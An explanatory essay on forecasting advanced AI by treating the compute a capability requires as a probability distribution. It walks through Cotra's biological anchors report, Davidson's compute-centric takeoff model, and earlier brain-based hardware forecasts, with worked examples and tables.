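# Uncertain AI capability thresholds as probability distributions over effective compute

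## What does it mean to give a capability threshold a probability distribution?

Forecasters of advanced AI often begin with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system. It has grown fairly smoothly, driven by spending, hardware prices and better algorithms, and forecasters can extrapolate it some years ahead with moderate confidence. But to predict when AI will be able to do, say, all the work of a programmer, they also need to know how much compute it takes to train such a system. Nobody knows this, and published guesses for AI that matches humans in general differ by more than a factor of a trillion.

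One approach is to treat the amount of compute a capability requires as an unknown number and give it a probability distribution, usually a very wide one. Combined with a projection of compute growth, the distribution gives the probability that the threshold will be reached by any given year. Ajeya Cotra made this approach well known with her 2020 biological anchors report, written for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. A summary by the research institute Epoch AI splits her forecast into how much compute the training will take and how likely it is that a developer can afford that much in a given year. Existing trends help a good deal in forecasting affordability but hardly at all in estimating the requirement, so the requirement gets the wide distribution.

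### The units

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Training PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, where "e24" means "times 10^24". Speed is measured in FLOP per second. A machine that performs 1e16 FLOP per second performs about 3e23 FLOP in a year. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM, so going from 1e26 to 1e29 FLOP is an increase of three OOMs.

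Algorithms improve too, so a FLOP today achieves more than a FLOP did in 2020. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) puts both kinds of progress on one scale by multiplying physical compute by the quality of the software, and calls the product effective compute. If software in 2025 is ten times as efficient as in 2020, then 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 count as 1e27 FLOP in "2020 algorithms". A requirement stated in 2020 FLOP must be compared with a growth curve that is also in 2020 FLOP. Whether all algorithmic progress fits on such a scale is disputed.

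The capability threshold is the smallest amount of effective compute with which developers could train a system that has some specified capability. This definition makes sense only if enough compute can substitute for ideas that nobody has had yet. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with that compute and design the training run.

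On that assumption, the threshold is a single fixed number. The distribution describes how likely a forecaster thinks each possible value is, so new evidence can change the distribution without changing the threshold.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

Suppose someone thinks that the threshold lies between 1e28 and 1e36 FLOP and has no further opinion. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of FLOP would put 90% of it between 1e35 and 1e36, because that is where 90% of the numbers are. A person who professed ignorance would end up nearly certain that the threshold is close to the top of the range. Spreading it evenly over the exponents gives each of the eight OOMs one eighth, which comes much nearer to what the person meant. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. (It is still a choice, and the bounds do a lot of work.)

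The growth curve is also simpler on this scale. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and their growth rates add. At a steady growth rate, each OOM takes the same time, so a distance in OOMs converts directly into years.

### The rule

Let x be the logarithm (base ten) of effective compute, and let F(x) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. Let c(t) be the logarithm of the effective compute that the best-funded developer can get in year t. If c(t) never falls, the capability is attainable by year t exactly when the threshold lies at or below c(t). The probability of that is

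P(attainable by t) = F(c(t)).

The table applies the rule to an invented threshold distribution. Its growth rates come from a simple version of Davidson's model. He estimates that effective compute in the largest run first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer keep increasing the share of the world's AI chips used for one run. In the table, the slowdown starts after four years.

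| OOMs above today's largest run | Probability that the threshold lies at or below this level | Years to get there, with the slowdown | Years to get there, at 0.7 OOMs a year throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30% | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 55% | 12 | 9 |
| 8 | 75% | 17 | 11 |
| 10 | 90% | 22 | 14 |

Interpolation gives the probability for a date between the rows, such as ten years from now. Under the slowing trend, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year for four years and 0.4 OOMs a year for the next six, a total of 5.2 OOMs. That is six tenths of the way from the second row to the third, so the probability is about 45%. Finding the median date means starting with a probability of 50% and working back to the date. Half the probability lies below 5.6 OOMs, which the slowing trend reaches after 11 years and the steady trend after 8.

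Between the second and third rows, the distribution has 12.5 percentage points of probability per OOM. If compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, that is 5 points a year, and at 0.7 OOMs it is almost 9. In general, the probability per year is the density of the threshold distribution at the current level multiplied by the speed of the trend, or f(c(t)) × c′(t), where f is the derivative of F. A year in which compute does not grow therefore adds no probability, even if the threshold plausibly lies just above the current level.

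Changing the compute path while keeping the same threshold distribution has moved a real forecast by a decade. Davidson used Cotra's distribution unchanged and got a median of 2043, compared with the 2053 he reports for her forecast. He attributes the difference to higher spending on the largest training run, to AI speeding up research, and to the chance that developers could reach full automation sooner by running their systems on enormous amounts of compute.

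The forecast probability may never reach 100%. In the table, 10% of the distribution lies beyond 10 OOMs, so if effective compute stopped growing there, the forecast would level off at 90%. Cotra's own curve reaches about 78% in 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary.

The path c(t) is also uncertain. If it does not depend on where the threshold lies, one can average F(c(t)) over the possible paths. But the path may well depend on the threshold. In Davidson's model, AI that automates research makes compute and software grow faster, so one has to simulate the threshold and the path together.

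"Attainable" is also a weaker word than "achieved". Cotra asked when the compute for a transformative system might come within a project's reach. Someone must still spend the money, gather the data, get the training to work and then deploy the system. One limitation Davidson lists for his framework is that it ignores the lag between developing an AI and putting it to use.

### What counts as a threshold

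People use "threshold" to mean a sharp jump in ability, a point someone chose on a smooth curve, or a level a regulator has written into a rule.

A sharp jump would mean that systems just below some level of compute fail at a task and systems just above it succeed. I doubt that AI generally behaves like this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general capabilities make no large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume a particular rate of progress in calendar time, since the inputs themselves may accelerate.

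If they are right, ability rises smoothly and most thresholds in forecasting are points that somebody chose. Shah and colleagues choose one when they define the capability at which misuse becomes a danger and map it to a test score. Davidson chooses one when he measures the run-up to full automation from the moment when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary, noting that one isolated success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and that at 50% the economy might already have changed beyond recognition.

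A regulatory level is a number set by a rule, which may attach duties to any model trained with more than that many FLOP. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see the appeal of such levels, since officials can observe compute more easily than ability. But they call them crude because the same compute can produce different capabilities and developers may arrange their training to stay under the limit. Since the rule states the number, a regulatory level needs no probability distribution and is not discussed further here.

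F(c(t)) works equally well whether the threshold is a sharp jump in capability or a chosen point on a smooth curve. Before a sharp jump, the performance of weaker systems may give little warning of how close the threshold is. On a smooth curve, their performance can reveal a lot, but some of the spread in F may come from vagueness about which point counts as the threshold, and experiments on compute won't remove that vagueness.

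### From one number to a distribution

The idea of predicting when AI will arrive from the hardware it needs is decades older than Cotra's report. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina because computer vision programs did a comparable job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 1e9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should correspond to about 1e14 instructions a second. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. The check works only if Kasparov's brain plays chess at about one thirtieth of its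 efficiency, which Moravec thought plausible but had not measured.

Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his estimate rose over time to 1e14. He started in the 1970s with 1e12, from a count of switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons and got 1e13. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

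In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result is 2e16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) gives 1e16 for reproducing what the brain's regions do and about 1e19, three OOMs more, for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.

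In the rule, a forecast from a single number makes F a step, 0% below the estimate and 100% above it, which removes all uncertainty about the requirement. Kurzweil knew that he might be wrong but argued that it hardly mattered. When the critic Edward Rothstein suggested, at a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought, Kurzweil answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by seventeen, and a billion by twenty-six. The arithmetic is right for the growth he assumed, roughly a third of an OOM a year. But a billionfold error would require hardware to keep that pace for another quarter of a century, and 26 years is a large error for anyone trying to plan. He also never said how likely each error was, and those probabilities would have given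 him a threshold distribution.

These early figures give the speed of a machine that could do the brain's work, whereas Cotra and her successors count all the operations of a training run, so the two are not on the same scale. For c(t), Moravec and Kurzweil mainly used the computing power that $1,000 would buy, while current models use the largest run that anyone will pay for. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, but he did not expect anyone to dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person. He therefore based his forecast on falling prices and arrived at the 2020s. Kurzweil added that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he hoped to get the software by copying the brain's design.

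Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware. Grace (2015) compared existing estimates with newly collected hardware prices and asked for more estimates that were relatively independent. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gave probabilities to dates rather than to amounts of compute. In Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, his mean was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He thought computer power was probably no longer the obstacle and the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. In the comments, Carl Shulman, whom Davidson later thanked for many of the core ideas of his model, objected that such a narrow range required explaining why other well-informed people disagreed with it.

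Cotra assigned probabilities to the compute required instead of the arrival date. Soon afterwards, another report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put distributions over the years of effort, the number of researchers and the amount of compute that human-level AI might take.

It is hard to say how well the early forecasts did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more recent forecasting model, which also tracks the growth of training compute but estimates the requirement from trends in AI benchmark performance rather than from the brain. It names Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg as the pioneers of the brain-based method and credits that method with a surprisingly good record. However, it judges the three against what their contemporaries would probably have said, and the dates Kurzweil and Legg predicted, in the late 2020s, had not yet arrived. It also says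 that Moravec's 1988 prediction was 2010 and his 1999 prediction was 2040, whereas Moravec himself remembered first predicting "2020 or 2030" for a $10,000 computer and later about 2030 for a $1,000 one.

### Different models, different targets

The models forecast different capabilities. Cotra's target is transformative AI (TAI), a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. He separately forecasts when there will be enough compute to run the copies needed to replace the people doing those tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* first dates an "automated coder", which could take over the work of an AI project's entire coding staff, and then more general abilities. Legg now uses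 two targets. According to The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

The choice of target can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Similarly, a lower median for an automated coding threshold does not contradict a higher median for a TAI threshold, because the two are different quantities.

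In practice, the distributions have been less sensitive to the target than this suggests. Davidson changed the target from TAI to AGI but kept Cotra's distribution, and Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same brain comparisons under a somewhat different definition of TAI. A change of definition that shifts the requirement by one or two OOMs is hard to notice when the plausible values span more than ten.

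## How did the biological anchors report build its distribution?

Most of that range of more than ten OOMs comes from uncertainty about which biological process AI training resembles. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to produce one. The estimate is about 1e24 FLOP if she counts only the computation a single brain does as it grows up, and about 1e41 if she counts every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She placed four estimates based on machine learning between these two, gave each of the six hypotheses its own distribution, and combined the distributions by weight. Every figure is in 2020 FLOP, with the same two to five years of preparation that Davidson allows.

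When Cotra released the report as a draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still very much in flux and that she had focused on the structure.

### The formula

Four of the six hypotheses use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. (This F is not the cumulative probability F(x) in the previous section.) People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them, and H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. Multiplying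 H by the number of data points gives the length of the training in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

For F, Cotra started from a colleague's study of the brain. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, and the processes inside neurons don't require much more computation than that, the brain runs at about 1e15 FLOP per second. Cotra then raised the figure by one OOM. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a transformative model could probably manage with somewhat less computation than a brain, which might lower the estimate by one OOM, but that human designs tend to be a couple of OOMs worse than natural ones. The result is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and the comparison between model and brain makes it uncertain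 by about three OOMs in either direction.

The parameter count, P, is derived from F, the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. These ranges give 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She chose one parameter for every 30 FLOP per subjective second, which gives about 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

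Cotra estimated the amount of data from experiments with language models and from theory, which suggests that the number of data points grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. She modeled the data points needed as KP^α, where P is the number of parameters. Her central values are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many data points.

Now suppose that H is one subjective year, or 3.2e7 seconds. A model with 3e14 parameters needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 data points, which is about 6.5e14, or two per parameter. The total is

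1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP.

Cotra reports a median of about 1e38 for this case. With horizons of 32 seconds and 9 hours, the same calculation gives 2e32 and 2e35, but her medians are 1e31 and 3e34. She ran a simulation that drew each input from its own distribution, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the distributions are lopsided.

Uncertainty about the brain enters the formula twice. If the model has to be ten times as powerful, it performs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs six times as many data points. An error of one OOM in F therefore becomes an error of almost two OOMs in the total.

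### Effective horizon length

The training requirement is proportional to H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude.

She gave Filan some examples of what counts as one data point. A language model predicts the next word and is immediately scored on it. A program learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student may work on a math problem for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal may live for years before it does or doesn't reproduce.

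Under a long horizon, each example contains a long sequence of steps that must happen one after another. A noisy signal, such as feedback on only half of a program's answers, requires more examples, but the program can process them in parallel.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts with how slowly current methods learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had 400,000 years of play. She thought that a transformative model would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do to take over arbitrary jobs or do research in an unfamiliar field. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, and she doubted that anyone would write a much better learning algorithm by hand. She thought researchers would more likely have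 to use the slow method to train a model that itself learns quickly, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection presumably made animals good learners in much the same way, over generations that lasted months or years. She therefore used the length of a generation as a naive default for how long it takes to tell which of two similar models learns better.

By 2020 meta-learning had achieved little, and the formula offers an explanation. Take a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Cotra assumed a horizon of one hour, 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. The requirement comes to 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar, and nobody had a good reason to spend that much on video games. (Her printed sum has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but the total is right for 3e9.)

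However, developers may find ways to shorten the horizon. They can reward a model for actions that usually lead to good results later, or have it imitate experts. They may be able to train it on short steps of reasoning and chain those together. Some long-term behaviour is also simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota program could win with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because its fast combat was so good that mediocre strategy was enough.

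Most tasks mix skills of different lengths, and the average length is very sensitive to the mix. Cotra illustrates this with a simple model in which timescales run from one second to 1e9 seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The share represents how well short-term skills carry over to longer tasks, so two people who disagree about that can differ by five OOMs in their compute estimates. In 2021, Cotra knew of no research that had measured this transfer directly.

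She dealt with this by splitting the range, somewhat arbitrarily, into three hypotheses. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, medium ones from 1,000 to 1e6 seconds (about 12 days), and long ones from 1e6 to 1e9 seconds (about 32 years). H has a log-uniform distribution within each.

### The six hypotheses

| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Weight | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
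| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | Training is within a few OOMs of the efficiency of a growing brain |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | Long-horizon learning has to fill in only as many parameters as the genome has bytes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | Feedback within hours or days is enough |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | Each data point takes months or years of experience, with no shortcut |
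| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | Training takes about as much computation as natural selection did |
| None of these suffices | higher still | 10% | 2020 methods fail even at that scale |

The neural-network hypotheses all assume a model about ten times as powerful as the brain, built like the large networks of 2020, with data requirements that scale as they did in existing models. They differ only in the horizon length, H. Cotra was fairly sure that training with short horizons would be enough for useful products such as customer service or code completion, and guessed that the resulting models could automate more than 5% of human labour by value. She was much less sure that it would be enough for a transformative model.

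Long horizons can also make training slow. If each round of learning requires a year of experience, a thousand rounds take a thousand years at human speed. Cotra expected developers would have to run such a model at thousands of inputs a second. They could also process many data points in parallel in each round. She told Filan that with 100 million data points it often works best to take 100,000 at a time, which leaves only 1,000 rounds. But she wasn't sure this would work for the longest horizons, and the report's dates don't include any extra time for slow training.

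For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra assumed that a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP per second, that is 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. She set the median a thousand times higher, at 1e27 FLOP, because models need far more data than people do and because human products tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The median rose to 1e28 FLOP when she removed amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She saw two ways the hypothesis could come true and thought both unlikely. The more plausible was a model that gets feedback every few seconds and is thousands of times less powerful than the brain, and the other was a brain-sized model that learns from vastly less data than the trends suggest.

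For the genome hypothesis, Cotra kept F at 1e16, set the parameter count to 7.5e8, about the number of bytes in the human genome, and gave H a range of 1 to 32 years. Taken literally, this describes a network that performs more than ten million FLOP per second per parameter, far outside the range of ordinary networks. She doubted that researchers could design one within a few years, because they would have to understand how the genome encodes a brain or invent something just as good. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a hint about how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network would need. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on that reading meta-learning the video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers had tried and failed to build such systems.

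The evolution figure is the product of time, population and computation per animal. Animals with neurons have existed for about 6e8 years, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumed that 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs about 1e4 FLOP per second. Together they performed 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Large brains hardly affect this total, because seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP per second add 7e24 FLOP per second, less than the worms, and humans have been numerous only very recently.

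She thought researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, so she gave this distribution a long tail towards lower values. But she left the median at 1e41, partly to make up for things the count leaves out, such as the precursors of neurons.

### The cost of the environment

The count also leaves out the animals' environment. Brains respond to what happens around them, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating terrain, food, weather and bodies as well as neurons. Critics of the report objected that this might take many OOMs more compute than simulating the neurons, in which case 1e41 FLOP would not be enough to repeat evolution.

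The report assumes that nearly all the compute goes into running the model rather than its environment. That is clearly right for a model that learns from text, code, images and video, since supplying that data takes almost no compute. Cotra thought such data would probably be enough for a transformative model, though she was not confident. For simulated worlds, she noted that a video game takes roughly as much compute to run as the program that plays it, and that larger models could probably still learn more from the same games.

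This answer is decent for the neural-network hypotheses but weaker for evolution. The evolution estimate is appealing because evolution is known to have worked once, in a very rich environment. Someone who replaces that environment with text or simple games is relying on a different argument.

How much the omission matters depends on how detailed the simulated environment has to be. The neurons in the estimate use 1e25 FLOP for each simulated second, so an environment that used another 4e24 would make almost no difference. Dividing that 4e24 across the Earth's surface (5e14 square metres) gives nearly 1e12 FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides, which might be enough for reasonably realistic physics. But if each of the 1e21 worms needed 1e11 FLOP per second for its own surroundings, the total would rise to 1e48 FLOP.

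Adding even seven OOMs to the evolution hypothesis would barely change the median date, because that hypothesis has a weight of only 10% and requires far more compute than developers could afford by mid-century. The extra OOMs matter more to someone who distrusts the hypotheses that require less compute and relies on 1e41 as an upper bound.

### Combining the hypotheses

Cotra began by estimating the probability that the amount of compute in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough, and said 90%. By her count, DeepMind trained AlphaStar with less compute than evolution used in a single second, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals could. She considered 75% defensible but saw no good argument for 50% or less. This estimate limits the model's later results. She told Filan that someone who sees only a 10% chance that any amount of compute in the biological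 range would be enough can never get more than about 10% for this century out of the model.

Next she put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, which left 10% for evolution. She regarded the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default because it scales up the methods of 2020 and assumes no shortcuts, though she could see how someone might say a third instead of 80%.

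She then divided up the 80%. The lifetime hypothesis got 5%, because companies could already have afforded much of the compute it calls for and because models plainly need more examples than people do. She gave the genome 10% and short horizons 20%, as several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the cost of training. Medium horizons got the most, 30%. If the naive horizon is several months, she found it quite likely that shortcuts would take two or three OOMs off it, and less likely that they would take off five or six. That left 15% for long horizons. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, the reverse of what the report has.)

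The combined distribution is a weighted mixture, so the probability that the threshold lies below a given level is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each hypothesis. If each hypothesis put all its probability on its median, the total would rise in steps spanning 13 OOMs, from 5% at 1e28 FLOP to 25% at 1e31, 35% at 3e33, 65% at 3e34, 80% at 1e38 and 90% at 1e41. Each hypothesis also has a wide spread, which smooths the steps and extends the range at both ends. Cotra told Filan that the whole distribution spans about 22 OOMs.

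Averaging the six estimates would have given a much narrower distribution than the mixture. Averaging suits noisy measurements of the same quantity, because their errors partly cancel. But these hypotheses contradict one another, and a person who is unsure whether training resembles childhood or evolution has no particular reason to bet on a point halfway between. The peak in the middle of the mixture comes from the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has its own supporting arguments.

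Cotra considered the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and they drew most of the criticism. As a check, she tried weighting all the hypotheses equally. She told Filan that the median hardly moved, but the probability for the next five or ten years changed considerably. Equal weighting roughly triples the share of the lifetime hypothesis, which supplies most of the probability of very early arrival.

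### From compute to dates

The other half of the forecast is the compute a developer can afford each year. The report calculates this from three curves, for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Each curve is a single estimate, whereas the threshold is a probability distribution.

The biological anchors report assumes that spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion in the mid-2020s and doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country, around 2050. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report, used past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide. The report also assumes that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling by six OOMs. Cotra had counted a fall of twelve OOMs over the previous 75 years and guessed that the next 80 would bring half as many.

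Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. She based the rate on OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of image recognition had improved 44-fold since 2012, and on an older study of progress in six domains. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits. Each hypothesis has its own rate and limit, with less room for improvement in those that require less compute. Lowering the requirement tenfold has the same effect as raising effective compute tenfold, but because the rates differ between hypotheses, the threshold distribution also changes shape over time. The probability that none of the hypotheses suffices falls from 10% to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs, and the difference is spread across the other hypotheses.

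A simplified calculation shows roughly where the median comes from. If spending, hardware and algorithms each double every two and a half years, each adds 0.12 OOMs a year, or 0.36 together. A billion dollars at 1e17 FLOP per dollar buys 1e26 FLOP, and five years of cheaper hardware and better algorithms raise that to about 1.6e27 in 2025, measured in 2020 FLOP. Reaching 3e34, near the middle of the mixture, requires another 7.3 OOMs, which takes 20 years at 0.36 OOMs a year and gives a date of 2045. The full model gives a somewhat later date because its curves flatten and 1e17 FLOP per dollar was optimistic for 2020.

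Epoch AI reports a probability of transformative AI of about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052. In 2021 the spreadsheet gave a median of 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She also focused on 2036, because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The spreadsheet gave about a 20% chance by then, but her own estimate was 12 to 15%. She thought the model overstated the chances in the near term, when regulation or other unforeseen bottlenecks might get in the way.

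During the interview with Filan, she changed some of the inputs and read out the results:

| Change to the model | Effect on the probability of TAI |
|---|---|
| Spending starts at $100 billion instead of $1 billion | Within five years: from 3% to 10% |
| Spending doubles every year instead of every two and a half | By 2036: from 20% to 25% |
| Algorithms never improve | By 2036: from 20% to 12%; by 2100: from about 80% to 60% |
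| "None of these suffices" stays at 10% | By 2100: from about 80% to 70% |

The first change raises affordable compute by two OOMs, which more than triples the five-year probability. It has little effect on later decades because spending reaches the same ceiling either way. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute grew faster than the report's curves projected.

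## How do compute-centric takeoff models use a threshold distribution?

Cotra's curves for spending, hardware and algorithms don't depend on how capable AI becomes. But AI that falls well short of the threshold may already earn a lot of money and speed up research. To allow for this, Davidson replaced the single threshold with a series of thresholds, one for each share of human cognitive tasks that AI can perform.

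In Davidson's model, AI can "readily" perform a task if the engineering and reorganisation needed to use it would be profitable and organisations could finish that work within a year if they prioritised it. Labour earns about half of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, so AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks by value would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He illustrates the idea with a picture by Moravec that shows human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide, which has already covered arithmetic and chess but not science and art.

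### The effective FLOP gap

Two numbers determine the whole series of thresholds. The first is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, for which Davidson's central estimate is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. (The published simulation results give the same figure for 2022 algorithms, a difference of only about a quarter of an OOM at his assumed rate of progress.) The second is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between that requirement and the requirement for 20% of tasks. His best guess is 10,000, or 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% threshold at 1e32 FLOP.

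The 1e36 figure comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain. Davidson describes his distribution as the same as hers, but a footnote lists two changes. He assumes that AGI needs one order of magnitude more compute than TAI, and he assigns a 4% probability, rather than 10%, to even evolution's compute being too little.

The gap had no earlier estimate to build on, so he collected several kinds of weak evidence:

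| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | A run 300 times larger than the largest so far would still not reach 20% | Less than 9 OOMs |
| Progress between language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might be enough | About 5 OOMs |
| Brain size and intelligence | A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 120 | 1 to 2 OOMs |
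| Difficulty of automating part of a job | If firms must reorganise work around a limited AI, AI that is worth the trouble may be nearly good enough for the whole job | Smaller |
| Horizon length | Feedback after seconds may be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest may need feedback after months | More than 5 OOMs |

The upper limit follows from the full requirement of 1e36 FLOP. Davidson took the largest training run so far to be 3e24 FLOP, 11.5 OOMs lower (his summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake). A run 300 times larger would use about 1e27 FLOP, and if that is still too little for 20% of tasks, at most 9 OOMs remain to the full requirement. He considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

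In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer disagreed with how the draft combined the evidence. The gap runs from the useful tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest. The range of human skill within one field is the wrong measure of this gap, because AI has passed the best humans in some fields and barely started in others. Brain size places all minds on one scale and ignores AI's uneven strengths, so the reviewer treats the brain comparison as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one. Another lower bound comes from language models, which seem likely to solve some test suites about 4 OOMs before others. With several lower bounds, one should use the highest instead of averaging them.

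This is a good objection. Davidson notes that the brain comparison doesn't account for AI's uneven strengths, yet it is part of why he lowers his estimate to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The reviewer adds that if reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, adds another 4 OOMs to the spread among language tasks, the total could exceed 8. But the difficulty of partial automation is a separate reason to expect a small gap, and it still applies. The upper limit also still applies, and it is lower if full automation needs less than 1e36 FLOP.

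### The thresholds in between

The model's code places the other thresholds at fixed multiples of the gap, measured in OOMs below the full requirement:

| Share of tasks | Distance below the full requirement | Requirement in the central case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1e36 |
| 50% | 0.57 gaps | 5e33 |
| 20% | 1 gap | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.21 gaps | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 1.36 gaps | 4e30 |
| 0% | 1.5 gaps | 1e30 |

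It interpolates linearly between these points on the logarithmic scale. For example, the 75% threshold is about 7e34, which is halfway between 5e33 and 1e36 on that scale.

Each share of tasks therefore has its own threshold distribution, but these distributions are not independent. Once a simulation has drawn a full requirement and a gap, those two values determine the thresholds for 10% and 50% of tasks.

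### The feedback loop

Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI when it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Developers then triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run every year until the share reaches a cap. Total spending on computation doubles about every three years. Inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year, and inputs to software research grow by 25%.

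He used past data to estimate how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, while the equivalent figure for software is 1.25. The wake-up affects hardware slowly, because a few years of larger budgets add little to a total built up over decades.

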